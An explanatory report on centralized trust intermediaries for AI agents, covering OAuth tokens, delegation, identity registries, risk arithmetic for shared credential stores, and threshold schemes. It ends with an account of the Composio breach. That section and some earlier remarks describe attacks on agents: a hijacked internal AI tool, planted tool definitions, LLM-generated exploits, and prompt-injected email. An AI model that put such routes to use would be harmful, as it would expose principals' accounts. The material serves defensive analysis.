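# Centralized trust intermediaries for AI agents: security risks and oversight benefits

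## What permission brokers, identity registries and preference stores do for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in other systems for a person or organization, called its principal. The service receiving an agent's request, such as a mail provider, bank or shop, is called the relying service. It has to decide whether to accept a request that comes from software instead of from its customer, and a third party often provides the basis for that decision. A permission broker stores or issues the credentials that agents use to access other services. An identity registry records which agents exist, who is responsible for them and which cryptographic keys belong to them. A preference store holds a principal's preferences, constraints and personal context for agents to consult. All three are trust intermediaries, third parties whose failure can break the security of dealings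 between principals, agents and relying services.

Whether a few central operators should run these functions is an open question. A central operator can cut off a misbehaving agent everywhere at once, which appeals to people who oversee these systems. But a single break-in or bad decision at that operator can also affect every customer. Computer security experts have argued over similar arrangements for decades, but understanding the argument requires knowing what the intermediaries do.

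### Booking a trip

Suppose a conference in Lisbon invites Ana to speak, and she tells her agent to book the trip using her mail, calendar and payment card. The agent can search the web for flights without permission, but it needs permission to read the invitation in her mailbox and to check her calendar for a meeting on the day she would fly back. Ana has already connected both accounts to a permission broker, which now gives the agent a token for each. A token is a digital credential that lets its holder use a service within stated limits, such as reading mail but not sending it.

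Several flights fit the dates. To choose one, the agent has to know that Ana dislikes leaving before seven, that her employer pays up to €600 and that she needs wheelchair assistance at the airport. A preference store holds this information. Some agents keep it in their own memory between sessions instead. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such memory helps personalization but also opens the way to leaks of private data and to planted entries. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) suggests something closer to a separate store, in which someone with several agents could set policy in one place, through an existing protocol called User-Managed Access, and have it propagate to all of them. Ana's dislike of early flights is advice to the agent, but the €600 limit is worth little unless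 some system outside the agent enforces it.

The agent needs to prove its identity to the airline's booking system. South and colleagues want any such service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person granted the permissions the agent is using. The airline can look up the agent's key in the identity registry, along with the company or person responsible for the agent. This confirms that it is dealing with an AI agent and helps establish whom the agent acts for. To verify the permissions, the airline relies on whoever issued the agent's token.

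Ana could paste her card number into the agent's instructions and tell it to stay within budget. South and colleagues advise against this, because her money would then be safe only if the model behaved predictably and nobody tricked it. They prefer to have the booking service store the card and enforce an explicit spending limit.

On November 12, 2026, four companies announced that an AI agent had searched for, booked, paid for and ticketed a flight on a major airline, according to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026). They were the travel-technology company Travelport, the agent's maker Booked AI, the card-vault company Basis Theory, and Mastercard. Basis Theory kept the card details in its vault, and the agent never saw the card number. The traveler approved the specific booking and its price beforehand. A Mastercard system tied that approval to the transaction,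 so a payment that didn't match would not go through, and any further purchase would need a new approval. This was a demonstration, not a product launch, and the companies disclosed neither the airline nor the price. Mastercard wants shopping agents to pay with tokenized versions of the card the consumer chose, as PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported, so someone also has to store the consumer's choice of card.

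### Keys and signatures

Most of these checks rest on digital signatures. The signer's software generates two very large numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can give to anyone. Working out the private key from the public one would take an impractical amount of computation. To sign a message, the software combines it with the private key to produce a signature. Anyone can then check the message and signature using the public key, and the check succeeds only if the holder of the matching private key signed exactly that message. If someone changes €580 to €5,800, the check fails. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) describes how Google's Agent Payments Protocol applies this to shopping. Ana's general instruction becomes a signed "Intent Mandate", and her approval of a particular purchase becomes a signed "Cart Mandate". The agent may generate the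 Cart Mandate itself if the purchase precisely meets the conditions of the Intent Mandate.

Verifying a signature does not show who owns the key. A swindler can instantly generate a key pair and label it "Ana's agent". In another Google protocol, Agent2Agent, operators publish "agent cards" that advertise an agent's name and skills, and they may sign these cards. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) observe in *AI Identity* that even signed cards are self-declared, because the signature protects the text from alteration but no third party attests that the text is true. Somebody has to vouch for the link between a key and a name. Identity registries do this for agents, as certificate authorities have long done for websites.

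### How OAuth grants a permission

The usual way to give software access to an account is OAuth 2.0. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the text of the standard, begins by describing the practice OAuth was meant to end, in which people gave applications their passwords. The application had to store the password, typically in readable form, and gained broad access to the account with no time limit. The owner could not revoke one application's access without changing the password, which cut off all the others too. A break-in at any one application exposed the password and everything it protected.

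OAuth gives the application a credential of its own. In Ana's case the mail provider's system is what the standard calls the resource server, and Ana is the resource owner. The client is the agent's software, or the permission broker working for it. An authorization server issues the tokens. The mail provider may run that server itself or leave it to a separate company, and one such server may issue tokens that many services accept. The most common form of the exchange goes like this:

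1. The client sends Ana's browser to the authorization server with a request for a certain scope, the list of actions or data that the token is to permit.
2. Ana logs in at the authorization server and consents, or declines. The client never sees her password.
3. The server sends her browser back to the client with a short-lived code.
4. The client presents the code to the authorization server directly, together with proof of its own identity, and receives an access token and often a refresh token.
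5. The client attaches the access token to each request. The mail provider checks that the token is valid and covers the request, and answers.

Each service defines its own scopes. The narrowest one available to Ana may be "read mail", which gives an agent looking for one invitation access to ten years of correspondence.

Access tokens expire, usually soon. In the examples in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a later extension of the standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, they last a minute or an hour. Expiry limits the harm from a stolen token, which matters because many access tokens are bearer tokens that work for whoever presents them. Otsuka and colleagues describe a stricter kind, where the issuer binds the token to a key and every use requires a fresh signature, so a thief needs the key as well.

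But Ana's agent may have to watch fares overnight, and she shouldn't have to wake up every hour to give consent. The client can instead use a refresh token, a long-lived credential that it sends only to the authorization server, never to the mail provider, in exchange for a new access token with the same or narrower scope. Anyone who holds the refresh token and can pass as the client it belongs to can keep getting access tokens until the refresh token expires or someone revokes it, making it invalid early.

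A principal with twenty accounts and several agents would soon have refresh tokens scattered across all of them. A permission broker stores these tokens in one place. In one design, the token vault, the agent holds only a handle, a reference with no value outside the vault. When the agent needs the calendar, it presents the handle, and the vault either makes the request itself or returns a short-lived token for that single call. Otsuka and colleagues note that stealing from the agent therefore yields nothing usable, and that revoking access only requires cancelling the handle. However, the vault still holds all the credentials.

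### Acting for Ana without being Ana

A service that receives an ordinary access token may be unable to tell whether it came from a user or the user's agent. South, writing for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online login, found in October 2025 that agents often could not be distinguished from their users. If such an agent deletes a message, the log shows the user deleting it. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues cited figures showing that only 21.9% of organizations treated agents as identities in their own right, while another 45.6% ran them on shared keys.

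The remedy is older than the problem. Jones and colleagues separate impersonation, in which the token identifies its holder simply as the user, from delegation, in which the holder keeps an identity of its own and the token identifies both. To get a token of the second kind, the client sends the authorization server one token that represents Ana and another that represents the agent. The server may then issue a combined one. Adapted to the trip, its contents might look like this:

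```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://airline.example.com",
  "exp": 1796472000,
  "scope": "booking.create",
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "trip-agent.example.com" }
}
```

The first two fields identify the issuer and the service the token is for. The expiry is noon UTC on December 5, 2026, written as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. The subject ("sub") is Ana, and the actor ("act") is her agent. The issuer signs the whole token, so the agent cannot change its own scope or remove its own name. Because the token identifies both Ana and the agent, the airline can log who authorized the booking and which agent made it, and it can refuse this agent without refusing Ana.

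If the agent passes the hotel search to a second agent, the server can nest one actor inside another, with the current one outermost. Jones and colleagues specify that access decisions consider only the token's main fields and the current actor, while earlier actors are listed only for information. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service along such a chain verify it back to the person at the start. In the April 2026 draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) says that existing specifications define no consistent way to represent the actor across different kinds of token, which is a problem even with a single agent.

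South and colleagues would go further and have Ana sign a delegation token herself. The token would refer to two others, one identifying her and one identifying the agent, and would include the limits of the grant and an expiry. Ana would first register the agent with her OpenID provider, the company that handles her logins, so that a shop or airline could ask the provider about it. This makes the grant much harder to fake, but it also turns the provider into an identity registry, and every service that checks the tokens has to trust what the provider issues.

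### What "trusted" means

In security engineering, a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, which is a short statement of what the system must guarantee. Calling a component trusted describes its role in the design and doesn't imply that it is trustworthy, meaning that it will not fail.

Suppose Ana's policy is that nobody spends her money without her approval. The company that issues her agent's payment tokens is trusted under that policy, even if she has never heard of it, because a false token from that company could let someone else spend her money. In the November demonstration, the agent never had the card number and so could not leak it, but Basis Theory could. The design moved trust from a language model to a company whose business is guarding card numbers. That is probably a good trade, but Ana still has to count that company as a risk.

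### What "centralized" means

Nottingham's *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* calls an Internet function centralized when one entity or a small group can exclusively observe, capture, control or extract rent from its operation or use. For trust intermediaries, it is more useful to ask the narrower question of whether one operator, acting alone, can affect many principals or agents.

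The location of a broker's servers does not determine whether it is centralized. FEE's *what does decentralization really mean*, an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, distinguishes the number of physical computers in a system from the number of people or organizations that control them. A broker with data centers on four continents can survive a fire in any one of them, but it is still centralized if a single administrator's account can export every refresh token. Nottingham cites large cloud and mobile operators, which have plenty of redundant equipment but generally run one codebase under one control system, so a fault in either may take down the whole service.

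An intermediary can be centralized even if it has competitors. Each of ten competing brokers could still lock out or expose its own ten million customers without anyone else's approval. Competition affects whether those customers can switch to another broker or already use a second one. A registry with no competitors could also be decentralized if, say, three of five independent organizations had to approve every change to it. Such a monopoly has other drawbacks, but no single member could remove an agent from the registry.

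### Four kinds of failure

Most failures of intermediaries involve theft of secrets, forgery of credentials, outage, or misuse by the operator or by those who can compel it. A stolen credential is genuine and stops working when it expires or someone revokes it, but nobody granted a forged one, so there may be no record of it to revoke. A thief who gets hold of an issuer's signing key can forge as many credentials as he likes. Misuse can happen without an intruder. Nottingham points out that a third party with unavoidable access can watch what people do and stop them from doing it, and that a state with authority over that party can use both powers.

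For Ana's trip the four look like this:

- Theft: an intruder copies the broker's refresh tokens and client credentials and reads Ana's mail, and the mail provider sees nothing but valid requests.
- Forgery: a swindler gets the registry to list his key under the name of Ana's agent, and the airline takes his requests for hers.
- Outage: the broker goes down while the airline is holding the fare, and the agent can neither pay nor write the flight into the calendar.
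- Misuse: an employee of the preference store looks up when Ana will be away from home, or a government orders the registry to strike off her agent the week before the conference.

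## How to estimate the risk of relying on one trusted party

To judge whether trust intermediaries are worth having, Ana would want to know how likely each kind of failure is and how much it would harm her. A regulator would also ask how many other people it would affect on the same day. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar, argued 25 years ago that designers of security systems usually skip this estimate.

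### Szabo's argument

*Trusted Third Parties are Security Holes* (Szabo, 2001) defines a security hole broadly, as any weakness that makes a business relationship more likely to go wrong, for instance through a loss of privacy or property. The weakness may lie in the code or in a company that the code relies on.

His next premise is that assuming a company is honest and competent does not make it so. A designer can prove a protocol secure on the assumption that the certificate authority works correctly, but somebody still has to hire and supervise the people who run it.

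Monitoring a trusted third party takes audits, personnel controls and law, all of which depend on paid human labor. Copying code costs almost nothing and computation gets cheaper every year, but these labor costs remain. Szabo concludes that the third party accounts for most of the cost and risk over a system's lifetime.

Szabo then claims that designers ignore this cost. He says they pick the protocol that is most elegant or needs the least computation, and add a third party wherever they cannot solve a problem. His main example was certificate authorities, and he had worked on building one himself. Verisign, the dominant authority at the time, charged several hundred dollars for a certificate, while the security software that used the certificate added only a few dollars to the price of a program. A third party that everyone must use also decides who may take part, and its fees do not reflect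 this drawback.

Szabo thinks the omission persists partly because some people profit from it. A company that hopes to be the next Visa has a reason to promote designs that need such a company, and auditors and lawyers make their living from the controls it requires. He advises designers to begin with the third party, estimate its cost and risk, and then fit the protocol to it. Ideally, the design needs no third party. Otherwise, it should split the job among several parties so that a few bad ones cannot break the protocol.

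The early premises are hard to dispute, since calling a trusted third party a security hole nearly restates what "trusted" means in security engineering. Only the claim about cost can be tested against evidence, and it has held up only in part. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, has issued free certificates since 2015, which suggests that Verisign's prices reflected a young market more than a general rule about third parties. The risk remains, because a free authority can vouch for the wrong key as easily as an expensive one.

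### What it costs to do without

Removing the third party has drawbacks too, and Szabo acknowledges many of them. The cryptography that replaces an intermediary can be too complex for a small project, and users who deal with many small intermediaries must keep track of more reputations. He accepts that the economy depends on companies such as Visa and Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety, and that no protocol is entirely free of trusted parties. Mark Miller, the computer scientist who prodded Szabo into writing the essay, said in a comment on Financial Cryptography's *Diamond governance* (2005) that the essay was good but its title was "over the top".

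That blog post was about a scandal at the Gemological Institute of America, which grades diamonds. A dealer alleged that laboratory workers had taken bribes to inflate the grades of two stones that sold for $15 million, and the institute fired four employees. The institute charged about $100 to grade a one-carat stone, and few buyers could grade one themselves. One commenter pointed out that buyers of stones worth millions normally get certificates from all four grading companies, and Szabo agreed. Buyers could therefore keep using third parties and pay for more opinions when the stakes justified it.

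If Ana gives up her broker, her laptop has to hold the refresh tokens for twenty accounts. The laptop becomes the security hole, and she has to install updates, keep backups and notice break-ins herself. A designer who counts the work of the broker's staff but not Ana's makes the same omission that Szabo criticizes.

Szabo also suggests leaving a small security hole open when the attack is not a serious threat. His example is SSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, which uses no certificate authorities and accepts some risk that an impostor intercepts the first connection. He knew of no case in which anyone had exploited this to spy on a user. An administrator connecting to her own server can check its key once by other means, but an airline that hears from Ana's agent for the first time has nothing to check the agent's key against, so the SSH remedy fails where an identity registry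 would be most useful.

### Check every request, share as little as possible

Even if the costs were known, two respected rules of security engineering would conflict here. Both are among the eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975).

Complete mediation requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder distrust reusing the result of an earlier check, because permissions may have changed since. A service that accepts an hour-long access token relies on an earlier check in this way. If Ana revokes her agent's access at 10:05, a token issued at 10:00 may work until 11:00 at any service that doesn't check it with the issuer. One solution is to send each request through a broker that always has the current permissions.

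The principle of least common mechanism is to minimize the machinery that several users share and all depend on. Any shared part may leak information between users, and making it satisfy all of them is harder than satisfying one. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore prefer to supply a procedure as a library rather than put it in the core of the operating system, since a user who doubts the library can replace it and avoid its mistakes. Ana doesn't have that option with a broker that every airline requires.

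The two rules are compatible, since complete mediation requires a check on every request but allows more than one checker. Each principal could run her own. However, a relying service would then have to find and trust thousands of checkers, and an overseer who wanted to stop an agent everywhere would have to contact thousands of operators. In practice, designers tend to accept shared machinery in exchange for thorough checking. How bad this tradeoff is depends on what happens when the shared part fails.

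### One store or a thousand

Suppose 1,000 principals each have their refresh tokens in some store, and any store has a 2% chance each year of a compromise that exposes everything in it. Both numbers are illustrative.

If all 1,000 share one store, everyone is exposed in two years out of 100 and no one is exposed in the other 98. On average, 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 principals are exposed a year. The average is also 20 if each has a separate store. Ana's own risk is 2% under either arrangement, so she has no reason so far to prefer one.

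The two arrangements differ in how far a year can stray from the average, which the standard deviation measures. For the shared store it is 1,000 × √(0.02 × 0.98), or 140. For separate stores that fail independently it is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4. With separate stores, between 11 and 29 principals are exposed in more than nineteen years out of twenty, and a year with no incident almost never happens. Dividing the principals equally among m independent stores divides the shared store's standard deviation by √m.

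| Stores | Principals in each | Average exposed per year | Standard deviation | Chance of at least one compromise in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20 | 140 | 2% |
| 10 | 100 | 20 | 44 | 18% |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 14 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 4.4 | nearly 100% |

Whether the spread matters depends on how harm grows with the number of people exposed. If it grows in proportion, the arrangements are equally harmful in the long run. It may grow faster, because mail providers and banks would have to replace everyone's credentials in the same week, and people might stop trusting agents. If harm grew with the square of the number exposed, the shared store would do about 48 times as much harm on average. Some harm grows more slowly. A thief who steals 1,000 mailboxes may have time to read only 50, and a large breach may be noticed sooner, which lets the operator revoke the tokens.

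Insurance data show that a few large claims can account for much of the total cost. Accounting Today's *Large orgs represent only 2% of cyber claims, but 51% of costs* reports on a study by the accounting firm RSM. Part of the reason is probably that large companies have more money to lose. A few years without a major incident at a large intermediary are therefore poor evidence that relying on it carries little risk.

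### Rich targets draw more attacks

The calculation so far gives a store the same 2% whether it holds one principal's tokens or a thousand, but attackers are more likely to target the store that holds more. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) models the value of an attack as the profit per victim multiplied by the number of victims, which explains why attackers have mostly ignored programs with few users.

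Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, add the attacker's costs. The two Federal Reserve researchers, who were writing in a personal capacity, had in mind a population of financial agents built on one AI model, but their algebra fits a shared store of tokens equally well. The attacker compares two options. Breaking into the shared store yields M for each of its K principals, costs c, and carries an expected penalty Π, because a spectacular theft brings the police. Breaking into one private store yields v and costs c₁, with little risk of punishment. For an attacker who cares only about money, the shared store becomes the better target once K exceeds

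```
K* = (c + Π − c₁ + v) / M
```

Suppose, using invented figures, that one principal's tokens are worth €50 to a thief whether they are in a private store or a shared one. A private store costs €20 to break into, while the shared store costs €100,000 plus an expected penalty worth €50,000. The shared store becomes the better target at about 3,000 principals, or about 5,000 if the operator doubles the cost of breaking in. A broker with ten million customers would have to raise the attacker's combined cost and penalty to roughly €500 million to make a single private store the better target. If security spending stays flat while the number of customers grows, the shared store will eventually become the better target.

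Nagaraj and Lee then let the attacker choose how hard to try. In their model, the chance of a successful attack rises in proportion to the prize, up to 100%. If the token store doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 principals, the yearly chance rises from 2% to 4%, and the average number exposed rises from 20 to 80. Splitting the original store into ten equal parts lowers each part's chance to 0.2%, and the average number exposed across all ten falls from 20 to 2. Under this assumption, splitting the store reduces the average harm as well as the spread.

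The history of malware offers some evidence that attackers favor widely used systems. Geer, Jardine and Leverett (2020), in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*, recall that attackers concentrated on Windows for years while Macs had a reputation for safety. Market share explains much of this, even if the two systems were equal in quality. In one formal model they cite, a rational malware writer would ignore the Mac until it had about a sixth of the market.

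But small targets may not always be protected by being unattractive to attackers. Tailoring an attack to each victim used to take a lot of human work, and *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* argues that language models can now do that work. The formula for K* compares the shared store with one private store, so it doesn't cover an attacker whose software can break into 5,000 private stores in an afternoon. For that attacker, a thousand laptops with the same unpatched program may be an attractive target.

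### Amateurs defend worse

Most people would also guard tokens less well than a company that does nothing else. Suppose the professionally run shared store has a 0.5% chance of compromise each year and each private store has a 5% chance (these figures are also invented). The shared store exposes an average of 5 principals a year, compared with 50 for the private stores. Centralizing cuts the average harm by 90%, but creates a 1-in-200 chance each year that everyone is exposed at once.

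An intermediary's size can improve its defenses. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gives the example of Gmail's spam filter, which learns from the mail of a vast number of users and protects each of them better than a private filter could. The paper also warns that centralization increases the harm if someone compromises the central system.

Geer and colleagues weigh a large provider's better defenses against the more frequent attacks it faces. In their hypothetical case, the provider repels 99.9% of attacks and a small firm repels 75%. If each faces one attack, the firm is far safer handing its security to the provider. If the firm would face one attack and the provider many, the provider is still the safer choice for up to 287 attacks, because its chance of repelling all of them (0.999^287) is slightly above 0.75. If the firm would face two attacks, that limit rises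 to 575. If attackers would never have noticed the firm, moving to the provider makes it less safe.

The example crudely treats each attack as an independent draw with fixed odds. Attackers learn from failure, and a provider with several layers of defense can stop an intruder who gets past the outermost one. Defensive skill also does not rise steadily with company size. The Office of Financial Research's *Cyberattacks and Firm Size* (2025) finds a U-shaped relation between size and preparedness, most pronounced in finance, where mid-size firms may be underprepared for the risks they face. In data on 300 enterprises that Geer and colleagues cite, large firms took a median of 47 days longer than small ones to fix half of the flaws that nobody was yet exploiting. A growing broker could therefore become a valuable target before it is well defended.

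An operator's incentives matter as much as its skill. *Efficient Cyber Risk* (Brolley, Cimon and Riordan, 2020) models trading platforms that choose how much to spend on security and a hacker who chooses how much to spend on breaking in. After a successful attack, the client loses assets but the platform loses only its fee. In large markets, a single consolidated platform is harder to break into than two competing ones. Clients still prefer the competitors, because a monopoly's higher fees outweigh the value of its extra security and because splitting their business limits how much they can lose in one attack. Breaking up the monopoly and requiring the smaller platforms to match its security spending also leaves clients better off than under the monopoly, with about the same vulnerability to attack. These results come from a model rather than a real exchange, but they suggest that the safest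 arrangement is not necessarily the best one for customers.

### What measured breach rates can replace

The assumed 2% has a precedent in an analysis by the Cyentia Institute, a research firm that studies security incidents. The analysis, reported by Claims Journal (2020), put the yearly chance of a data breach at 2% for small and mid-sized companies and about 50% for the 250 largest US firms.

Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) estimates that a typical organization's chance of having at least one significant incident in a year rose from 2.5% in 2008 to 9.3% in 2024. Using 9.3% instead of 2%, both arrangements expose an average of 93 principals a year, with standard deviations of about 290 for the shared store and 9 for separate ones.

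The study also gives multipliers by size, from 0.60 for firms with annual revenue under $10 million to 3.46 for those above $100 billion. Multiplying these by the overall rate gives very roughly 6% and 32%. This gap does not measure how strongly attackers prefer large targets, because a giant company also has more employees who can make a mistake and more offices for an intruder to try. The gap has also narrowed since 2008, as the chance has risen for small firms and fallen for the largest.

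None of these rates exactly matches the one used in the model. They include ransomware, accidental disclosures and system failures as well as thefts, and many such incidents would never reach a vault of tokens. Cyentia Institute calls its estimate an upper bound because it divides by the number of organizations already in its incident database, which excludes those with no recorded incidents. But the estimate also counts only incidents that became public, which could make it too low. For a permission broker, testing a range of values is therefore better than treating 9.3% as a forecast.

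Nagaraj and Lee's deeper objection to relying on past incidents is that most recorded attacks come from criminals after money, who avoid the best-defended systems and the attention that comes with hitting them. A state preparing for a conflict may hardly care what the attack costs, and would go for the shared system straight away. Even a long record of modest crimes is weak evidence about that attacker, so they prefer stress tests that assume a catastrophe to tests based on past incidents. Their own parameters are illustrative, and they consider the attacker's capability the least certain.

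### Many authorities can be worse than one

Adding operators can increase the risk. Suppose an airline accepts an agent's key if any one of 100 identity registries vouches for it, and each registry has an independent 1% chance per year of vouching for an impostor. The chance that none of them does so in a given year is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one does is about 63%, compared with 1% for a single registry. To bring the combined risk back to 1%, each registry's chance of failure would have to fall to about 0.01% per year.

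Ana cannot protect herself by choosing the best registry, because the swindler will choose the worst. Websites face a similar problem because browsers accept certificates from many authorities, and most of those authorities are allowed to vouch for any site.

Each of the 100 registries can affect every principal on its own, so the system contains 100 centralized intermediaries, even though it looks decentralized. The thousand separate token stores were safer in a catastrophe because each could expose only its own principal. A failed registry might also harm only one principal, if an attacker forges a single identity, but the attacker can choose which principal to impersonate.

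### Requiring several parties to fail

The remedy is to make the airline demand more than one approval. Saltzer and Schroeder called the idea separation of privilege and compared it to a bank's safe-deposit box, which needs two keys. In a threshold scheme, any k of n parties must cooperate to use a key or approve an action, so a thief has to compromise at least k of them. If each has the same chance p of compromise and they fail independently, the chance that the thief succeeds is

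```
P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ    for i from k to n
```

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i parties out of n. The formula adds the chances that exactly k fail, exactly k + 1 fail, and so on up to all n. With k = 1, it gives the 63% figure for the hundred registries.

For a 3-of-5 scheme with p = 2%, exactly three failures can occur in ten ways, with a combined probability of 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98², or about 0.0077%. Exactly four failures are about a hundredth as likely, and five add almost nothing. The chance of three or more failures is therefore about 0.008%, or 1 in 13,000, compared with 1 in 50 for one operator.

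A high threshold keeps thieves out but can also lock out the owner. Szabo noticed this in mix networks, which pass a message through a chain of relays to hide its sender. One honest relay is enough to protect privacy, but one broken relay loses the message. Suppose each of five parties is also out of service 2% of the time, another illustrative figure:

| Parties that must cooperate | Chance per year that a thief can use the key | Chance at a given moment that the owner cannot |
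|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 310 million |
| 2 of 5 | 1 in 260 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 3 of 5 | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 4 of 5 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 260 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 310 million | 1 in 10 |

### Flaws that everyone shares

All these small numbers assume that the parties fail independently. If there is also a 0.5% yearly chance of a flaw that all five share, such as a bug in the software they all run, the chance that the 3-of-5 scheme fails becomes 0.5% plus 99.5% of 0.008%, or about 0.51%. That is about 65 times the earlier result, and the shared flaw accounts for more than 98% of it. Halving each party's own failure rate would hardly change the total. A single operator running the same software would have a total risk of about 2.5%, so the scheme is still about five times safer, down from hundreds of times safer without the shared flaw.

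The 0.5% figure is invented, but separate companies do share flaws. In 2016 attackers overwhelmed Dyn, a company that translated website names into network addresses. Geer and colleagues recount that the attack disrupted 69 internet companies, including Netflix, Spotify and Twitter. These companies had their own engineers, but they had all bought Dyn's service. Brolley and colleagues similarly conclude from their model that a security system shared by competing platforms may be stronger than any platform's own, but that an attacker who breaks it can steal from all of them.

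Having separate teams write separate software helps less than one would hope. Running several versions of a program and taking a majority vote is based on the assumption that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, using 27 versions that programmers had written independently to one specification. Different versions often had similar errors, so the benefit may be additive but not multiplicative, as the University of Washington's *Probably not* puts it. Advocates of the method objected that a stricter development process had kept failures independent in their own experiments.

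In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no practical test can justify assuming that failures are independent where they must be extremely rare. For example, a scheme expected to fail once in 13,000 years could really fail once in 200, and a decade without trouble would look much the same in either case.

The question has become practical again because AI has made it cheap to write extra versions of a program. Five versions used to cost about five times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with many versions written by language models. If one model writes all five, the mistakes it tends to make could appear in each, so there is reason to expect the versions to be less independent than the human-written ones Knight and Leveson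 studied.

Operators that share no code can still share a weakness. Nagaraj and Lee find that dividing a system into isolated segments limits the damage from one break-in, but only if breaking into each segment takes separate work. They call for separate credentials, identity systems and suppliers. If the administrators of five independent companies all sign in through the same login provider, an attacker who breaks into that provider may be able to reach all five.

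## Permission brokers and the theft of stored access

A permission broker runs the kind of shared token store described in those calculations as a business. Since August 2025, thieves have taken tokens in bulk from at least four companies that held them for other people. One of them, Composio, is a permission broker. The others, Salesloft, Context.ai and Klue, held similar stores of tokens so that their own products could reach customers' accounts.

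### What a broker stores

Composio's broker connects agents to more than 1,000 applications. Its customers are developers, but the accounts it can reach belong to the developers' users. If the startup that built Ana's travel agent uses Composio, she may never notice, because the startup can put its own branding on the page where she connects her accounts.

Composio's documentation page *Authentication* describes how Composio gets access to a user's accounts. The first time the agent needs Ana's calendar, it posts a link in the chat. She opens the link, logs in at the calendar provider and consents to give access to Composio, which acts as the OAuth client. Composio encrypts the tokens, stores them under an ID that the startup chose for her, and renews the access token before it expires. If a service doesn't support OAuth, she provides an API key instead, a fixed secret that often works until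 someone deletes it.

O'Leary (2026), in *Two questions every security review asks us*, an article on Composio's blog, follows a single request through the company's systems:

1. The startup's software sends Composio the action it wants, Ana's ID and the startup's own Composio API key.
2. Composio checks that the key covers this project and that the administrator's rules allow the action. It renews Ana's token if necessary.
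3. Composio starts a container, an isolated computing environment that exists only for this call. It decrypts the token and attaches it to the request to the calendar provider.
4. The provider's answer goes back to the startup. Composio discards the container and logs the call.

The agent never sees the token. A malicious email can still trick the agent into misusing its access, but only through actions the administrator has allowed.

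By default, Composio logs the full request and response and keeps them for up to a year. If Ana's agent opens a letter from her doctor while looking for the conference invitation, the broker may hold a copy of the letter long after she returns from Lisbon. The startup can turn off this storage for future calls, but copies already in the log stay there until they expire.

Composio encrypts stored tokens with a separate key for each project, and protects those keys with another key in Amazon's key management service. Someone who steals a copy of the database therefore cannot read the tokens. But the broker has to decrypt a token to use it, and an intruder who can run code where this happens may be able to read the token too.

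Other brokers work similarly. Auth0, a login company, offers a Token Vault that stores users' access and refresh tokens. Arcade, a competitor of Composio, manages the token store itself unless the customer hosts the whole system. Composio's *Packaged proof* reports more than a million connected accounts.

### Why unattended agents need lasting credentials

Because Ana's agent checks fares overnight, the broker has to hold a refresh token or API key for it. According to *Agent credentials at scale* (Choubey, 2026), another Composio article, the shortest-lived access tokens last minutes to hours, long-lived OAuth tokens last days to months, and API keys often last indefinitely.

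Unattended work also gives developers a reason to request broad scopes. If an agent lacks a permission it needs and no one is there to approve it, the agent has to give up or wait. Developers can avoid this by requesting every permission at the start. Unless the developer creates a custom set, Composio also applies the same scopes for an application to every user who connects it, so a user who needs one feature may grant as much access as a user who needs them all.

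Composio lets administrators narrow what an agent may do, for example by allowing it to read mail but not delete it. The broker enforces that limit itself, so the token may still permit deletion at the mail provider. A thief who copies the token and uses it directly is limited only by the token's scope. In *The Hidden Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, Morag (2026) connected test accounts to Composio in a laboratory. The resulting Gmail token could read, send and delete all mail, and the GitHub token covered private code and the automated workflows that build it.

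Choubey recommends rotating refresh tokens, so that each renewal issues a new token and cancels the old one, and a stolen copy soon stops working. Rotation helps where the relying service supports it, but a thief can do a lot before the next renewal, and API keys don't renew automatically.

### The Composio breach

On May 21, 2026, an intruder took thousands of these credentials from Composio. A security bulletin by Composio (2026) traces the intrusion through three of the company's systems. The intruder first used an internal AI agent tool that monitored the company's infrastructure and reported broken connectors, the software that links the broker to each application. Through that tool, the intruder gained control of automated systems that repaired the connectors, then planted false tool definitions in the environment where Composio decrypts tokens and executes calls for its customers.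 The intruder was eventually able to run any code in that environment.

A broker with a thousand connectors can hardly repair each one by hand whenever an application changes, so it automates the repairs. The repair system needs control over many connectors at once, which makes it an attractive way in for an intruder. But a typical customer would think of the vault as the sensitive part and might never ask about the repair system.

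Composio described the intruder as highly skilled and probably helped by advanced AI, and reported that the intruder tried many combinations of exploits generated by a language model. A company has some reason to portray its attacker as formidable, but the description fits the earlier argument that language models can take over attack work that people used to do by hand.

The intruder also took Gmail tokens belonging to some Composio employees and used them to get into secondary systems that let people log in by clicking an emailed link. A stolen Gmail token may therefore expose every service that sends login links to that mailbox, even those with no connection to the broker.

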